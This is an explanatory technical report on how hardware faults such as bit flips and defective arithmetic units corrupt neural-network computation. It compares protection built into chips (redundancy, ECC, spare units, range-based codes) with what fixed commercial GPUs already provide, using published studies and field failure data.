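# Model-level and hardware-level fault tolerance for neural networks on chips that cannot be redesigned

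## How do hardware faults change what a neural network computes?

A fault-tolerant neural network keeps giving right or nearly right answers when the chip it runs on malfunctions. A bit in memory can flip, or a multiplier can return a wrong product, and the network goes on computing with the bad number. Engineers can guard against this in the chip's circuits, in the software that runs on the chip, or in the network itself. Buyers of a finished processor cannot change its circuits, which is the main argument for putting the protection in the network. Ahmadilivani, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Effective Fault Tolerance for CNNs Using Parameter Vulnerability Based Hardening and Pruning*, also argue that protection in the network is more flexible than protection in the chip and no less general. Whether that holds depends a good deal on the type of fault and where it occurs.

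A neural network is, mechanically, a great deal of simple arithmetic in layers. Sze, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks*, write the work of one layer as

y_j = f( Σ_i W_ij · x_i + b )

Here the x values are the activations that enter the layer, the W values are its weights, b is a constant called the bias, and f is a simple non-linear function. The outputs y are also activations, and they become the next layer's input. Training sets the weights. Running the trained network on new data is called inference. In an image classifier, the last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the answer.

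A chip computes the sum by multiplying one weight by one activation, adding the product to a running total, and repeating. Each multiply-and-add step is called a multiply-accumulate operation, or MAC. AlexNet is an image classifier that is small by current standards, but the version Ahmadilivani and colleagues tested needs about 42 million MACs to process one small picture.

### Where the numbers sit

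*Full Stack Optimization of Transformer Inference* (Kim, Hooper and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual layout of an accelerator, a chip that specialises in this arithmetic. External memory (DRAM) holds the weights and activations of the whole network. A smaller memory on the chip, the global buffer, holds the portion in current use; in a GPU or CPU, caches do a similar job. The arithmetic happens in a grid of processing elements, each with a MAC unit and often a few tiny memories called register files. A read from DRAM can take roughly 200 times the energy of a MAC, so designers try to use each number many times once it has been fetched. Because of this reuse, a bit flip in a weight held in a register corrupts every product computed from that weight until the chip loads a fresh copy.

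Chips also contain control logic, which decides where the network's numbers go but does no arithmetic on them. Tyagi, Jeyapaul and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of faults in each block of Arm's Ethos-U55, an accelerator core for embedded devices, in *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator*. The core has a controller that moves data in from external memory, a central controller that hands out tasks and steers data to and from the MAC array, a decoder that reads the weights and dispatches them, the MAC array itself, a unit that applies f, and a shared buffer. The study simulated over two million faults for each network. Faults in the blocks that steer data and decode weights generally led to more wrong answers than faults elsewhere, even though the control unit takes up little silicon. A fault-tolerance scheme that models faults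 only as wrong weights leaves out faults in how data is steered.

### Three kinds of fault

A fault is a physical defect or disturbance, and an error is the wrong value or action it produces in the computation. *PHOENIX* (2026), a paper on recovering from failures in language model training, places the boundary between the two at the point where the disturbance becomes visible to the software, which many faults never reach.

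*ITHICA* (2026), a paper on errors from defective chips, traces transient (temporary) faults to energetic particles, either neutrons from cosmic rays or alpha particles from the chip's own packaging. A particle leaves electric charge in the silicon, and enough charge in the wrong spot flips a bit. The particle can also cause a brief voltage glitch at the output of a logic gate, which does harm only if a flip-flop (a one-bit store inside the circuit) captures it. Either way, the silicon is undamaged and the next calculation comes out right. *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe, 2024) adds another cause, electrical disturbance within memory chips, which attackers can provoke deliberately through a weakness known as RowHammer.

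Permanent faults come from manufacturing defects that testing missed, from wear, and from design bugs, which affect most or all chips in a batch. A typical result is a stuck-at fault, in which one point in the circuit is fixed at 0 or 1 regardless of the input.

Intermittent faults come and go, which *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) attributes to timing. A slightly degraded transistor or wire delays a signal. At some voltages and clock speeds the signal still arrives before its deadline, but at others the circuit stores a wrong value. These faults can be very rare. For *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 23 defective GPUs from the clusters where ByteDance trains language models, and reran on each one the exact work that had first raised suspicion. The error rate ranged from every run on the worst GPU to about one run in a hundred million on the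 best. Three quarters of the faults appeared only after the machines entered service, which suggests ageing.

*How Meta keeps its AI hardware reliable* (Meta, 2025) uses "transient" for some load-dependent faults that count as intermittent in this report.

### Masked, corrected, detected, silent

A fault can have four outcomes. It may be masked, which means the output is the same as it would have been without the fault. It may be corrected, usually by error-correcting code (ECC), a few extra stored bits that allow memory errors to be repaired. The common kind of ECC can repair one flipped bit in a word but can only detect two, so two flipped bits lead to the third outcome, a detected unrecoverable error (DUE), and the hardware halts the program. The fourth is silent data corruption (SDC), a wrong result with no warning from the hardware.

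Error-correcting code (ECC) protects stored values but does not catch errors in arithmetic such as multiplication. At Adept, an AI company, a program produced corrupted values without crashing, and the ECC counters looked normal. The company's engineers concluded that the hardware had miscalculated.

Studies define these outcomes differently, which makes their percentages hard to compare. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, count crashes as DUEs, while Zheng and colleagues list crashes separately. *PHOENIX* groups crashes and frozen systems together as "failures". For a language model, Chai and colleagues count any change in any output token (a word or piece of a word) as an SDC. For an image classifier, the Ethos-U55 team recorded an SDC only when the top-scoring class changed, so a disturbance that changed every score but not the top-scoring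 class did not count.

A silent error can persist through many inferences without showing up in system monitoring. In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) irradiated a small board whose external memory had no ECC. The board was classifying ten images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. In one block of 100 inferences, the first 61 answers were correct and the remaining 39 were all "bird", although none of the images showed a bird. The answers kept arriving every 23 or 24 milliseconds, the process kept running, and the system log, a limited memory test and the power readings showed nothing unusual. The wrong answers continued until the scheduled reload of the accelerator ended the observation, so nobody knows how long they would have lasted.

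The same campaign produced seven interruptions in which the workload stopped and needed anything from a process restart to a power cycle. Memon and colleagues count these separately from wrong answers because a watchdog timer can detect a stopped program, while detecting wrong answers such as the birds requires checking their content. They put reports of corrected memory errors in a third category, which they do not consider failures.

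### One flipped bit

How much damage a flip does depends mostly on which bit it hits. The standard 32-bit floating-point format spends one bit on the sign, eight on an exponent and 23 on a fraction, and the value of an ordinary number is

± (1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − 127)

The weight 0.5 has a fraction of zero and an exponent of 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the leading 0 gives 11111110, which is 254, and the weight becomes 2^127.

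| Bit that flips | What 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.50000006 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.0 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | about 2.7 × 10^-20 |
| Highest exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10^38 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |

Of the 32 possible single-bit flips in a 32-bit floating-point weight of 0.5, 31 leave the weight between −0.5 and 1. The other, in the highest exponent bit, produces a number close to the largest the format can hold. Multiplying that number by an activation of 2 overflows to infinity. If a later step subtracts infinity from infinity, the result is NaN ("not a number"), and any sum that includes NaN is also NaN. Any weight smaller than 1 in magnitude is vulnerable to the same flip, because its highest exponent bit is always 0.

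Chai and colleagues flipped bits inside the instructions of language models running on an NVIDIA A100 GPU. In one case, a flip changed a value of about 0.2 to 6.8 × 10^37 and caused silent data corruption, a wrong result with no error reported. Flipping the highest exponent bit caused silent data corruption in up to about 24% of runs on the GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 models, compared with less than 1% for the low-order bits.

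Bit flips usually do less damage when weights are stored as integers. Many networks for small devices use 8-bit integers, each representing a number of equal steps. The highest bit is worth 128 steps, so a single flip changes the value by at most that much. If a step is 1/128, the weight 0.5 is stored as 64, and the worst flip turns it into −64, or −0.5, which is wrong but of the same order as the neighbouring weights. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues review earlier experiments in which fixed-point networks withstood random flips better than floating-point ones. But the same review describes an attacker who broke an 8-bit image classifier by flipping 13 carefully chosen bits out of 93 million.

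Registers hold memory addresses as well as the network's numbers. A bit flip in an address can make the program fetch the wrong data, write a correct result to the wrong place, or, if the new address is illegal, crash. Chai and colleagues attribute 11% of the SDCs they examined to bad addresses and the rest to bad numbers. Most of the DUEs they could explain came from illegal memory accesses.

### Counting flips

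Most experiments on networks corrupt many bits at once and report the bit error rate, or BER, the fraction of bits that they flip. For 32-bit weights the count is simply

flips = BER × number of parameters × 32

Ahmadilivani and colleagues tested three unprotected classifiers this way. They flipped stored parameters at random, measured accuracy, and averaged over 1,000 repetitions.

| Network | Parameters | BER | Flips (approx.) | Accuracy before | Accuracy drop |
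|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 21.6 million | 5 × 10^-7 | 346 | 73.15% | 26% |
| VGG-11 | 9.2 million | 5 × 10^-8 | 15 | 92.85% | 24.07% |
| VGG-16 | 34.0 million | 5 × 10^-8 | 54 | 73.20% | 31.17% |

Flipping 15 of VGG-11's 295 million bits cut its accuracy by a quarter on average. If flips fall evenly over the 32 bit positions, 15 flips hit a highest exponent bit about once in every two runs. The average drop therefore probably combines many runs with little change and a minority in which the network collapsed. AlexNet needed about 11 flips of a highest exponent bit per run to suffer similar harm, so networks do not all fail at the same BER. *Statistical Modeling of Soft Error Influence on Neural Networks* (2022) contrasts one set of experiments in which accuracy fell sharply at 10^-7 with another in which the decline began only above 10^-5.

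Reliability engineers measure failures over time, which a BER does not, using a unit called the FIT (failures in time). One FIT is one expected failure per billion hours of operation. The strictest automotive safety grade, ASIL-D, allows a whole chipset fewer than 10 FIT, as Tyagi, Jeyapaul and colleagues note. At 10 FIT each, a million chipsets running continuously would still produce a failure every 100 hours on average.

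A FIT rate can be converted into the time needed to reach a given BER. *Characterizing and Improving the Resilience of Accelerators in Autonomous Robots* (2021) uses a raw rate of 20.49 FIT per megabit for chips of the 16-nanometre generation. AlexNet's weights fill about 692 megabits, so if all of them sat in such memory without ECC, one bit would flip about every eight years, and 346 flips would take some 2,800 years. Published rates differ widely. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues cite an estimate of a 10% chance per month of at least one flip in a network of more than 10 million parameters, which is around twenty times what the 16-nanometre figure implies for 10 million. Even so, the BERs in the table are far higher than stray particles would cause in one healthy device on the ground. It is better to treat them as a stress test, or as a stand-in for harsher conditions such as heavy radiation,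 memory at too low a voltage, or a deliberate attack.

*Resilience of Deep Learning applications* (2023), a systematic review of the field, separates the fault model (what happens in the hardware) from the error model (what the experimenter corrupts), and observes that studies sometimes leave out the link between them. Random single-bit flips in weights are an error model, so they are a stand-in for hardware faults. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports that single-bit flips are a minority of the corruptions that reach the output inside a real GPU.

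### Why most errors vanish, and why that is no guarantee

Networks tolerate many errors. *Fault-Tolerant Deep Learning* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2022) gives three reasons. First, the function f often flattens its input. ReLU, for example, turns every negative number into zero, which also removes any error the number carried. Second, pooling layers summarise a patch of activations by one value and discard the rest. Third, a classifier's answer depends only on which score is highest, so the scores can change somewhat without changing the answer. Besides these three reasons, a zero activation cancels even a weight of 10^38, since zero times any finite number is zero.

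Language models show the same tendency. Chai and colleagues saw abnormal outcomes, including crashes, in 21.7% of runs on average with a single random flip per run, and in 85.6% with eight flips. If each flip had an independent 21.7% chance of causing harm, eight flips would cause harm in 86% of runs, which is close to the measured figure. Any one flip therefore seems likely to be masked, but the chance that at least one causes harm grows with the number of flips.

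A permanent or intermittent fault has repeated opportunities to corrupt a computation. Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues accept the common intuition that training tolerates an occasional transient error, because training is already noisy and one bad update among billions has little effect. They doubt that this holds for a defect that corrupts the same operation step after step. Meta, which puts silent errors in its fleet at about one per thousand devices, calls the self-resilience of training inadequate in most realistic cases. Persistence also matters in inference. A wrong activation usually disappears with the input that produced it, whereas a wrong weight in memory is used in every answer until someone reloads it.

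Liu and colleagues point out that accuracy also varies substantially with where the faults occur, so a good average is a poor guide to how the chip in a particular car will perform. For a safety engineer, that uncertainty is itself a defect and the reason to add protection deliberately.

Such protection can work at three levels. Hardware-level protection builds redundancy or checking into the chip's circuits or architecture. Kernel-level protection adds checks to the kernels, the programs that carry out a network's operations on the chip, without changing the chip or the model. Model-level protection changes the network's weights, structure or training so that the network tolerates, detects or corrects errors.

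## What protection can be built into a chip, and what does it cost?

The simplest hardware-level protection is a second copy of a circuit. Both copies do the same work, and a comparator signals an error if their outputs differ. Engineers call this dual modular redundancy, or lockstep when the copies are whole processors running the same instructions in step. The comparison can't show which copy is wrong, so the chip has to repeat the work or stop. Triple modular redundancy (TMR) adds a third copy and a voter circuit that passes on whatever result at least two copies produce, so the work can continue.

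Let p be the probability that one copy gives a wrong result on a given task. If the copies fail independently and the voter is perfect, two copies are wrong with probability 3p²(1 − p) and all three with probability p³. Adding these gives

P(failure) = 3p² − 2p³

For p = 0.01, the result is 0.000298, which is 34 times better than a single copy. The gain shrinks as p grows and disappears at p = 0.5. Above that, three copies do worse than one.

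In practice the voter can fail too. If it fails once in a thousand tasks, the total failure probability per task rises from 0.0003 to about 0.0013, and the voter causes most of the failures. Faults that hit all three copies at once, such as a dip in the supply voltage, have a similar effect. If they cause one in ten of a copy's failures, they add 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 to the total. A design bug is the extreme case, because three identical copies all make the same mistake and the voter passes it on.

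The formula also assumes that every task starts with three healthy copies, which is not true if a flipped bit stays in one of them. *Safe-NEureka* (Tedeschi, Ghionda and colleagues, 2026) describes how the designers of a data-compression chip for a CERN detector dealt with this. They triplicated only the registers on the fast data paths, since new data soon overwrites an error there. For the blocks that hold fixed settings, including the network's weights, they triplicated everything and added automatic correction to stop errors from building up.

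Tedeschi and colleagues estimate that duplicating hardware takes at least twice the original area, and triplicating it takes at least three times.

### How memory repairs a flipped bit

A few check bits are enough to locate an error in memory, so protecting it does not require full copies of the data. The usual scheme is SECDED (single-error correction, double-error detection), which can be illustrated with a word of four data bits.

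Number seven positions from 1 to 7. Positions 1, 2 and 4 hold check bits and the other four hold data. Each check bit looks after a group of positions:

- check bit 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7
- check bit 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7
- check bit 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7

When the memory writes a word, it sets each check bit so that its group contains an even number of 1s. The data 1011 becomes 0110011. An eighth bit, here 0, makes the number of 1s in the whole word even.

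Suppose position 6 flips, leaving 0110001. When the memory reads these bits, it counts the 1s in each group again. Group 1 is still even, but groups 2 and 4 are odd. Adding the numbers of the failed groups gives 2 + 4 = 6, which is the position of the flipped bit, and the memory flips it back. This works because no two positions belong to the same combination of groups.

If position 3 flips as well, groups 1 and 4 fail, and their sum points to position 5, even though that bit is correct. The eighth bit prevents position 5 from being wrongly flipped, because two flips leave the total number of 1s even.

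| Group checks | Whole-word check | What the memory does |
|---|---|---|
| All pass | Passes | Delivers the word |
| Some fail | Fails | Flips back the bit at the indicated position |
| Some fail | Passes | Reports two flips, which it cannot repair |
| All pass | Fails | Resets the eighth bit, which was the one that flipped |

Three flips make the total odd again. The memory may then "repair" a healthy bit and deliver a wrong word without warning.

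For 64 data bits, the group checks must distinguish an error at any of the 64 data positions, an error at any of their own positions, and no error. Six checks give only 64 patterns, which is too few, but seven give 128, which is enough for the 72 cases. The whole-word bit brings the total to 8 check bits per 64 data bits, a storage overhead of 12.5%. Shorter words need proportionally more check bits. The memory around the Safe-NEureka accelerator, for example, uses 7 per 32 data bits, or 22%.

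Because the code can repair only one flip per word, a flip must be repaired before another occurs in the same word. Some chips include a scrubber, a circuit that periodically reads through the memory and repairs single flips. Tedeschi and colleagues cite a rate of about 5 × 10^-10 flips per bit per day in low Earth orbit, but up to 10^-2 in the higher geostationary orbit during an extreme solar event. At the higher rate, a 39-bit word would get 0.39 flips a day on average. After one day without scrubbing, about 6% of words would hold two or more flips, too many for SECDED to repair.

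### An accelerator that duplicates on demand

Safe-NEureka, an accelerator for satellites, combines copies and codes. A satellite might use the same chip to avoid a collision, where an error could be fatal, and to sort cloudy photographs from clear ones, where an error would hardly matter. Tedeschi and colleagues therefore split a grid of 16 processing elements into two halves that can run in either of two modes. In performance mode, each half does different work. In redundancy mode, both halves do the same work one clock cycle apart, so that a brief disturbance hitting both is less likely to cause the same error in each. The chip compares the results before writing them to memory and, if they differ, recomputes that small block of the output.

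The controller makes up only about a tenth of the accelerator, but it directs every processing element. Tedeschi and colleagues triplicated it and protected the memory interface with ECC. They had found that faults in an unprotected controller seldom froze the accelerator. More often, a fault corrupted a value such as a counter, a loop ended early, and the accelerator returned a wrong result with no sign of an error.

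The costs for one typical layer, from the completed chip layout, were as follows.

| | Original design | Performance mode | Redundancy mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area (mm²) | 0.235 | 0.271 | 0.271 |
| Power (mW) | 218.5 | 234.7 | 241.7 |
| Time (µs) | 20.36 | 21.4 | 38.94 |
| Energy (µJ) | 4.45 | 5.0 | 9.4 |

The extra area is only 15% because the second copy uses half of the existing grid. Duplication takes more time and energy, but only when redundancy mode is on.

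Tedeschi and colleagues then injected 100,000 simulated faults per test into the circuit's gates and storage elements. In the original design, 6.5% to 7.6% of them led to a wrong result in memory. Redundancy mode cut this to between 0.20% and 0.25%, and the chip corrected every error it detected. Nearly all the remaining failures came from faults in the voters and the ECC circuits, which the simple TMR formula treats as perfect.

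Repeating a small block also takes much less time than restarting the whole job. On a layer of moderate size, one repeat added 0.48% to the running time. In a simulation, restarting from software halved performance at about 2,000 faults per second, while the built-in repeat halved it only at about a million.

### Protecting only the sensitive arithmetic

Since a network can tolerate many small errors, a designer can save area by protecting only the parts where errors do most harm. In their survey, Liu and colleagues describe two early versions of this idea. Christoph Schorn's group proposed a grid in which only some processing elements are hardened, and those compute the important neurons (a neuron here is one output value of a layer). Hamid Reza Mahdiani's group triplicated only the adder cells that affect the high-order bits of the result.

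Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Layer Optimization for Fault-Tolerant Deep Learning*, combined the two. They ranked neurons by gradient, a measure of how strongly the network's output reacts to a small change:

f(x + Δx) − f(x) ≈ Δx · f′(x)

A small error Δx in a neuron changes the output by about f′(x)Δx, so errors in neurons with large gradients f′(x) have a larger effect. Flipping a high-order bit causes a large error, for which this approximation doesn't hold, so ranking neurons by gradient is only a rough guide to how much their errors affect the output.

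An automated search then determined how much to protect. For a grid of 32 × 32 processing elements, it set the share of neurons treated as important at 5%. A separate unit with 52 multipliers recomputes those neurons and triplicates their top two or three bits, while the main grid triplicates only the top bit. The design also restricts which bits of a long intermediate sum may become the next layer's 8-bit input, so the middle columns of the multiplier, which contain the most circuitry, no longer need protection. Compared with the simplest form of triplication, this cut the redundant area by 71% on average.

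The targets were an accuracy loss below 3% at a BER of 10^-4 and below 5% at 2 × 10^-4 for the image classifiers VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Designs with loose accuracy targets added less than 5% to the area of the computing grid, while those with strict targets added more than 40%. Running time hardly changed, whereas triplicating whole sensitive layers on the existing grid nearly doubled it. Memory traffic grew by 8.2% for VGG-16 and 9.9% for ResNet-50, relative to the size of the weights.

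Other designs of this type have higher overheads. Tedeschi and colleagues list overheads of 30.6% in area, 33% in energy and 11% in time for Aphelios, an accelerator that duplicates its control logic and recomputes only the most significant neurons on a smaller second grid.

These savings make the protection depend on the network. In the design by Zhang and colleagues, software has to work out in advance, for every new model, where each important neuron will be placed on the grid. The accuracy figures come from flipping bits in weights and neurons in software, which simulates hardware faults less directly than Safe-NEureka's gate-level tests.

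### Spare units for broken ones

A permanently faulty processing element corrupts every sum that passes through it. In *HyCA*, Liu, Chu and colleagues (2021) simulated stuck bits in a grid of 1,024 elements running ResNet-18. Accuracy mostly fell to zero once more than 1% of the elements were faulty.

The traditional remedy is a spare element for each row or column, which works badly when faults share a row. If ten faults are scattered at random over 32 rows, the chance that no two share a row is about one in five. Manufacturing defects tend to cluster, which makes shared rows more likely.

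HyCA has a pool of 32 spare multipliers that can stand in for any element in the grid. The chip tests itself at power-on and records the faulty elements in a table. Small buffers hold recent inputs and weights. The pool runs 32 clock cycles behind the grid, uses the buffered values to recompute the faulty elements' sums, and overwrites the wrong results in the output buffer. The network's output is then the same as on a fault-free chip, so accuracy does not change. Retraining the network around the faulty elements would need less hardware, but each faulty chip would need its own training run and perhaps a new safety certificate.

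Repairing up to 32 faults, or 3.13% of the grid, adds no time. Beyond that, the chip switches off whole columns and runs more slowly. The spares can also fail, so each group of four multipliers in the pool has its own spare. Tedeschi and colleagues put HyCA's extra area below 3% and note that its designers did not quantify power or energy.

The pool can also look for new faults caused by ageing. It recomputes a sample of each element's work in turn and compares the results. Scanning the whole grid takes 1,056 cycles, and every layer in all four networks tested ran long enough for a full scan. But a scan finds only faults that are still present when it reaches the affected element, so it is too slow for transient faults, as Tedeschi and colleagues argue.

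### Bounding an error instead of removing it

Some memory faults damage far more bits than SECDED can repair. In the stacked memory used with AI chips, one defective driver circuit can corrupt 32 neighbouring bits. *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) is designed around the 16 check bits that GPU memory already provides for every 256 bits of data. Restoring a 32-bit number exactly after such a fault can take 64 check bits, so RangeGuard restores only the number's rough size.

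Each number gets a short label for the range it falls in. One version for 16-bit floating-point numbers has four ranges:

| Magnitude | Replacement value |
|---|---|
| Below 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 to 4 | 2 |
| 4 to 8 | 4 |
| 8 and above | 8 |

When writing data, the memory controller computes the labels, derives 16 check bits from them, and stores the check bits with the unchanged data. When reading, it recomputes the labels and uses the check bits to find any that have changed. If a weight of 0.3 has become 10^38, its label has moved from the lowest range to the highest, and the controller delivers 0.5 instead. If 0.5 has become 0.75, the label is the same, so the controller delivers 0.75.

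The check bits can repair two 32-bit pieces of a 256-bit block, however many of their bits have flipped. In simulations where a fault corrupted the whole block, the decoder reported an uncorrectable error in 99.998% of cases.

The top range has no upper limit, although Ko and colleagues call the remaining error bounded. With the four ranges above, a single bit flip can turn 10 into 1.8 × 10^20 without changing its label. The ranges were chosen on the assumption that most values in a language model lie within about ±12, so only a few numbers are exposed to such errors. A flipped sign also goes undetected, because the table uses only the exponent.

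In tests with a realistic mix of small and large memory faults, the accuracy of ResNet-50, an image classifier, dropped sharply without protection at a bit error rate of around 10^-8, and that of two Llama language models at around 10^-10. With RangeGuard, ResNet-50 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 stayed close to their normal accuracy up to 10^-7, and the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 up to 10^-6, so the language models gained much more than the image classifier.

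The circuit is tiny. One encoder and decoder together take 5,000 to 11,100 square micrometres in a 28-nanometre process, depending on the version, and draw about a milliwatt. Each read takes one extra clock cycle, which slowed a simulated GPU by 0.008% on average.

An approximate value is useless in a program or a memory address, so the operating system has to mark which regions get RangeGuard and which keep ordinary ECC. The ranges also have to match the spread of the network's values. Accuracy fell sharply when Ko and colleagues set them for a much narrower or wider spread. RangeGuard fits in the check bits that GPUs already have, but it needs new circuits in the memory controller, so the owner of a finished GPU cannot add it.

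### What a hardware guarantee covers

Exact protection in hardware works for any network because it checks the arithmetic regardless of what the numbers represent. In *RedMulE-FT*, Wiese, Item and colleagues (2025) give a good example of a clearly stated guarantee, for an accelerator that multiplies matrices. In its protected mode, neighbouring rows of the grid compute the same result, and check bits travel with the weights. A fuller version also duplicates the control logic. The researchers injected a million simulated faults into each version.

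| Version | Extra area | Faults that led to a wrong result or a timeout |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | none | 7.08% |
| Data protected | 2.3% | 0.65% |
| Data and control protected | 25.2% | none seen |

With no failures in a million trials, the true failure rate is below about 0.0003% at 95% confidence. Reducing the rate from 0.65% to that level took ten times as much area as the first improvement, though control logic would take up a smaller share of a larger grid. The protected mode runs at half speed, and about 12.6% of the injected faults made the accelerator repeat the whole multiplication.

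The figure applies to a single transient fault in the logic gates, with no second fault while the work is repeated. Wiese and colleagues did not test faults in the clock and reset wiring. Repeating the work does not help with a permanent fault, because the faulty copy is wrong again and the two copies still disagree. RedMulE-FT and Safe-NEureka would therefore detect a permanent fault but could not work around it. HyCA can work around one, but it misses most transient faults.

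In their survey, Liu and colleagues presume that protection at the level of circuits and architecture can give better guarantees than protection in the model, because it deals directly with more types of real fault. They add that relying on it alone can be prohibitively expensive as networks grow. The designer also has to decide how much protection to include before anyone knows how the chip will age or where it will be used. Once the chip is made, the user can choose only among the modes and spares built into it.

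## Which chips cannot be changed, and what protection do they already have?

Chip makers usually license some of a chip's blocks from firms such as Arm. These ready-made blocks, called cores, come in soft, firm or hard form, and whether a customer can add protection to the chip depends on the form.

A soft core is supplied as source code in a hardware description language, which software turns into logic gates. The licensee could in principle rewrite any part of it, for example to triplicate the controller or add spare multipliers, but the licence may forbid changes, and an edited core needs new testing, which is much of what the licensee paid to avoid. Suppliers usually offer a list of options instead, such as the number of MAC units.

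A firm core is a netlist, which lists the gates and the connections between them. The licensee still decides where the gates go on the silicon. A software tool can also replace every flip-flop with three flip-flops and a voter, even if the licensee doesn't understand the design. It is much harder at this stage to make two halves of a grid check each other, as Safe-NEureka does, because a netlist shows little about which gates belong to which unit.

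A hard core is a finished layout for one manufacturing process. The licensee cannot change anything inside it, but can put two copies on the chip and compare their outputs, or add ECC to memory outside the core.

| What the customer receives | What the customer can change in the circuits |
|---|---|
| Soft core | Anything the licence permits |
| Firm core | Placement, wiring and mechanical additions such as tripled flip-flops |
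| Hard core | Only what surrounds the core |
| FPGA | The design loaded onto the chip, but not the chip underneath |
| Finished CPU, GPU or edge accelerator | Nothing |

One design can fall into two rows. Arm's Ethos-U55 is a soft core for a company that builds it into a microcontroller, but part of a finished chip for a company that buys that microcontroller for its cameras.

An FPGA (field-programmable gate array) is a chip whose logic blocks the user connects by loading a configuration file. The user can later replace a plain accelerator with a triplicated one, if there is room. The manufacturer fixes the underlying hardware, including the memory that holds the configuration. A flipped bit in that memory changes the circuit itself, and the change lasts until someone reloads the file. Many FPGAs also contain ordinary processor cores, which the user cannot alter.

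The chips in the last row are fixed chips, and most people who run neural networks use one. These chips have whatever protection the manufacturer built in, which varies a good deal with the chip's price and purpose.

### What a data-centre GPU does about a bad bit

NVIDIA's A100 and the newer H100 are among the better-protected chips. Both use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted next to the processor. SECDED codes cover the A100's main memory, caches and register files, according to *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025).

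If one bit in a word flips, the GPU corrects it and the program continues. The only trace is an increase in the count of corrected errors. If single-bit flips recur at the same address, NVIDIA's driver treats them as an uncorrectable error, presumably because repetition suggests a damaged cell.

If two bits in a word flip, ECC can only report them. NVIDIA's *Response to Uncorrectable Contained ECC Errors* describes what follows:

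1. Error containment. The driver terminates the program that was using the bad data, so that the error does not spread.
2. Page offlining. The driver marks the surrounding page, a block of memory that the system hands out as a unit, as unusable. Other programs keep running.
3. Row remapping. At the next reset the GPU swaps the faulty row of memory for a spare one, and the page returns to service.

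These steps protect the other programs on the GPU and the ones that run later, but they don't recover the lost data, and the program that hit the error has to start again. If containment fails, the whole GPU needs a reset.

NVIDIA lists these features for three generations, Ampere (which includes the A100), Hopper (the H100) and Blackwell, but chips within a generation can differ. NVIDIA's *Supported GPUs* covers five chip families. All five have row remapping, but only three have containment and page offlining. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a harsher response on Ampere workstation cards such as the RTX A6000, where an uncorrectable error aborts every running program and leaves the GPU unusable until someone resets it.

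A stronger code could repair more errors, but Sullivan, Saxena and colleagues (2021) explain in *Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM* that correcting the failure of a whole memory chip is impractical on a GPU, because each read comes from a single memory chip. They fired neutrons at HBM, found that multi-bit errors tended to fall close together, and designed codes for that pattern. These codes need no more check bits than SECDED and cut the risk of silent corruption by up to five orders of magnitude, but only the manufacturer can build them into a GPU.

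### Where the documentation stops

Manufacturers document how they protect storage and, to a lesser extent, communication. NVLink, which connects NVIDIA GPUs, attaches a checksum to its data and resends any packet that fails the check. Manufacturers publish much less about other hardware. Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025), in *Story of Two GPUs*, found little information on how the rest of the GPU recovers from failures, and neither they nor Zhu and colleagues mention any protection for the arithmetic units. NVIDIA may protect these units without saying so, but a buyer cannot count on it. ECC does not protect them, as Adept's engineers found.

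The GPU system processor (GSP), a small processor on the GPU that does some of the driver's work, is one of the thinly documented parts. Cui and colleagues counted 3,857 logged GSP errors on the A100s they studied, compared with 34 uncorrectable memory errors. Nearly all the GSP errors either recurred or left the GPU unusable until a reset. Some may come from bugs in the GSP's software rather than faults in the silicon. The H100s had only three logged GSP errors, an improvement the researchers credit to better drivers and closer integration of CPU and GPU.

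### Two and a half years on Delta

Cui and colleagues took these figures from the logs of Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois with 448 A100s and 608 H100s. The logs cover 11.7 million GPU-hours, with 9.6 million on the A100s and 2.1 million on the H100s, which arrived later.

| | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory per GPU | 40 GB | 96 GB |
| Uncorrectable memory errors | 34 | 24 |
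| of which two flips in one word | 1 | 17 |
| of which repeated single flips | 33 | 7 |
| Mean time between uncorrectable errors, per GPU | 283,271 hours | 88,768 hours |

An A100 therefore had an uncorrectable memory error about once every 32 years, and an H100 about once every ten. At that rate, a job that uses all 608 H100s at once would have an error about every six days.

Most of the difference comes from the H100 having 2.4 times as much memory. Per gigabyte, its time between errors was only about a quarter shorter, and with 34 and 24 errors to compare, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. Chance is a less likely explanation for the 3.2-fold figure, but that figure is imprecise. If the errors were independent, the true ratio probably lies between about 1.9 and 5.4. They may not have been independent, since both of the H100 memory failures that the paper describes in detail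 happened on the same node (a computer with four of these GPUs), five days apart.

The H100s in question are also part of a combined CPU and GPU package, the GH200, so H100s sold separately may behave somewhat differently.

The recovery features kept the GPU usable after 22 of the H100s' 24 uncorrectable errors (92%). In 59% of cases, the GPU successfully marked the row for remapping. In another 33%, the remapping failed, but the driver contained the error by ending the affected program. With so few errors, the true rate could be anywhere from about 73% to 99%. The study also lists 19 uncontained memory errors on the H100s and only 14 contained ones, which is consistent with the 92% figure only if many of the 19 were repeats of the same incident.

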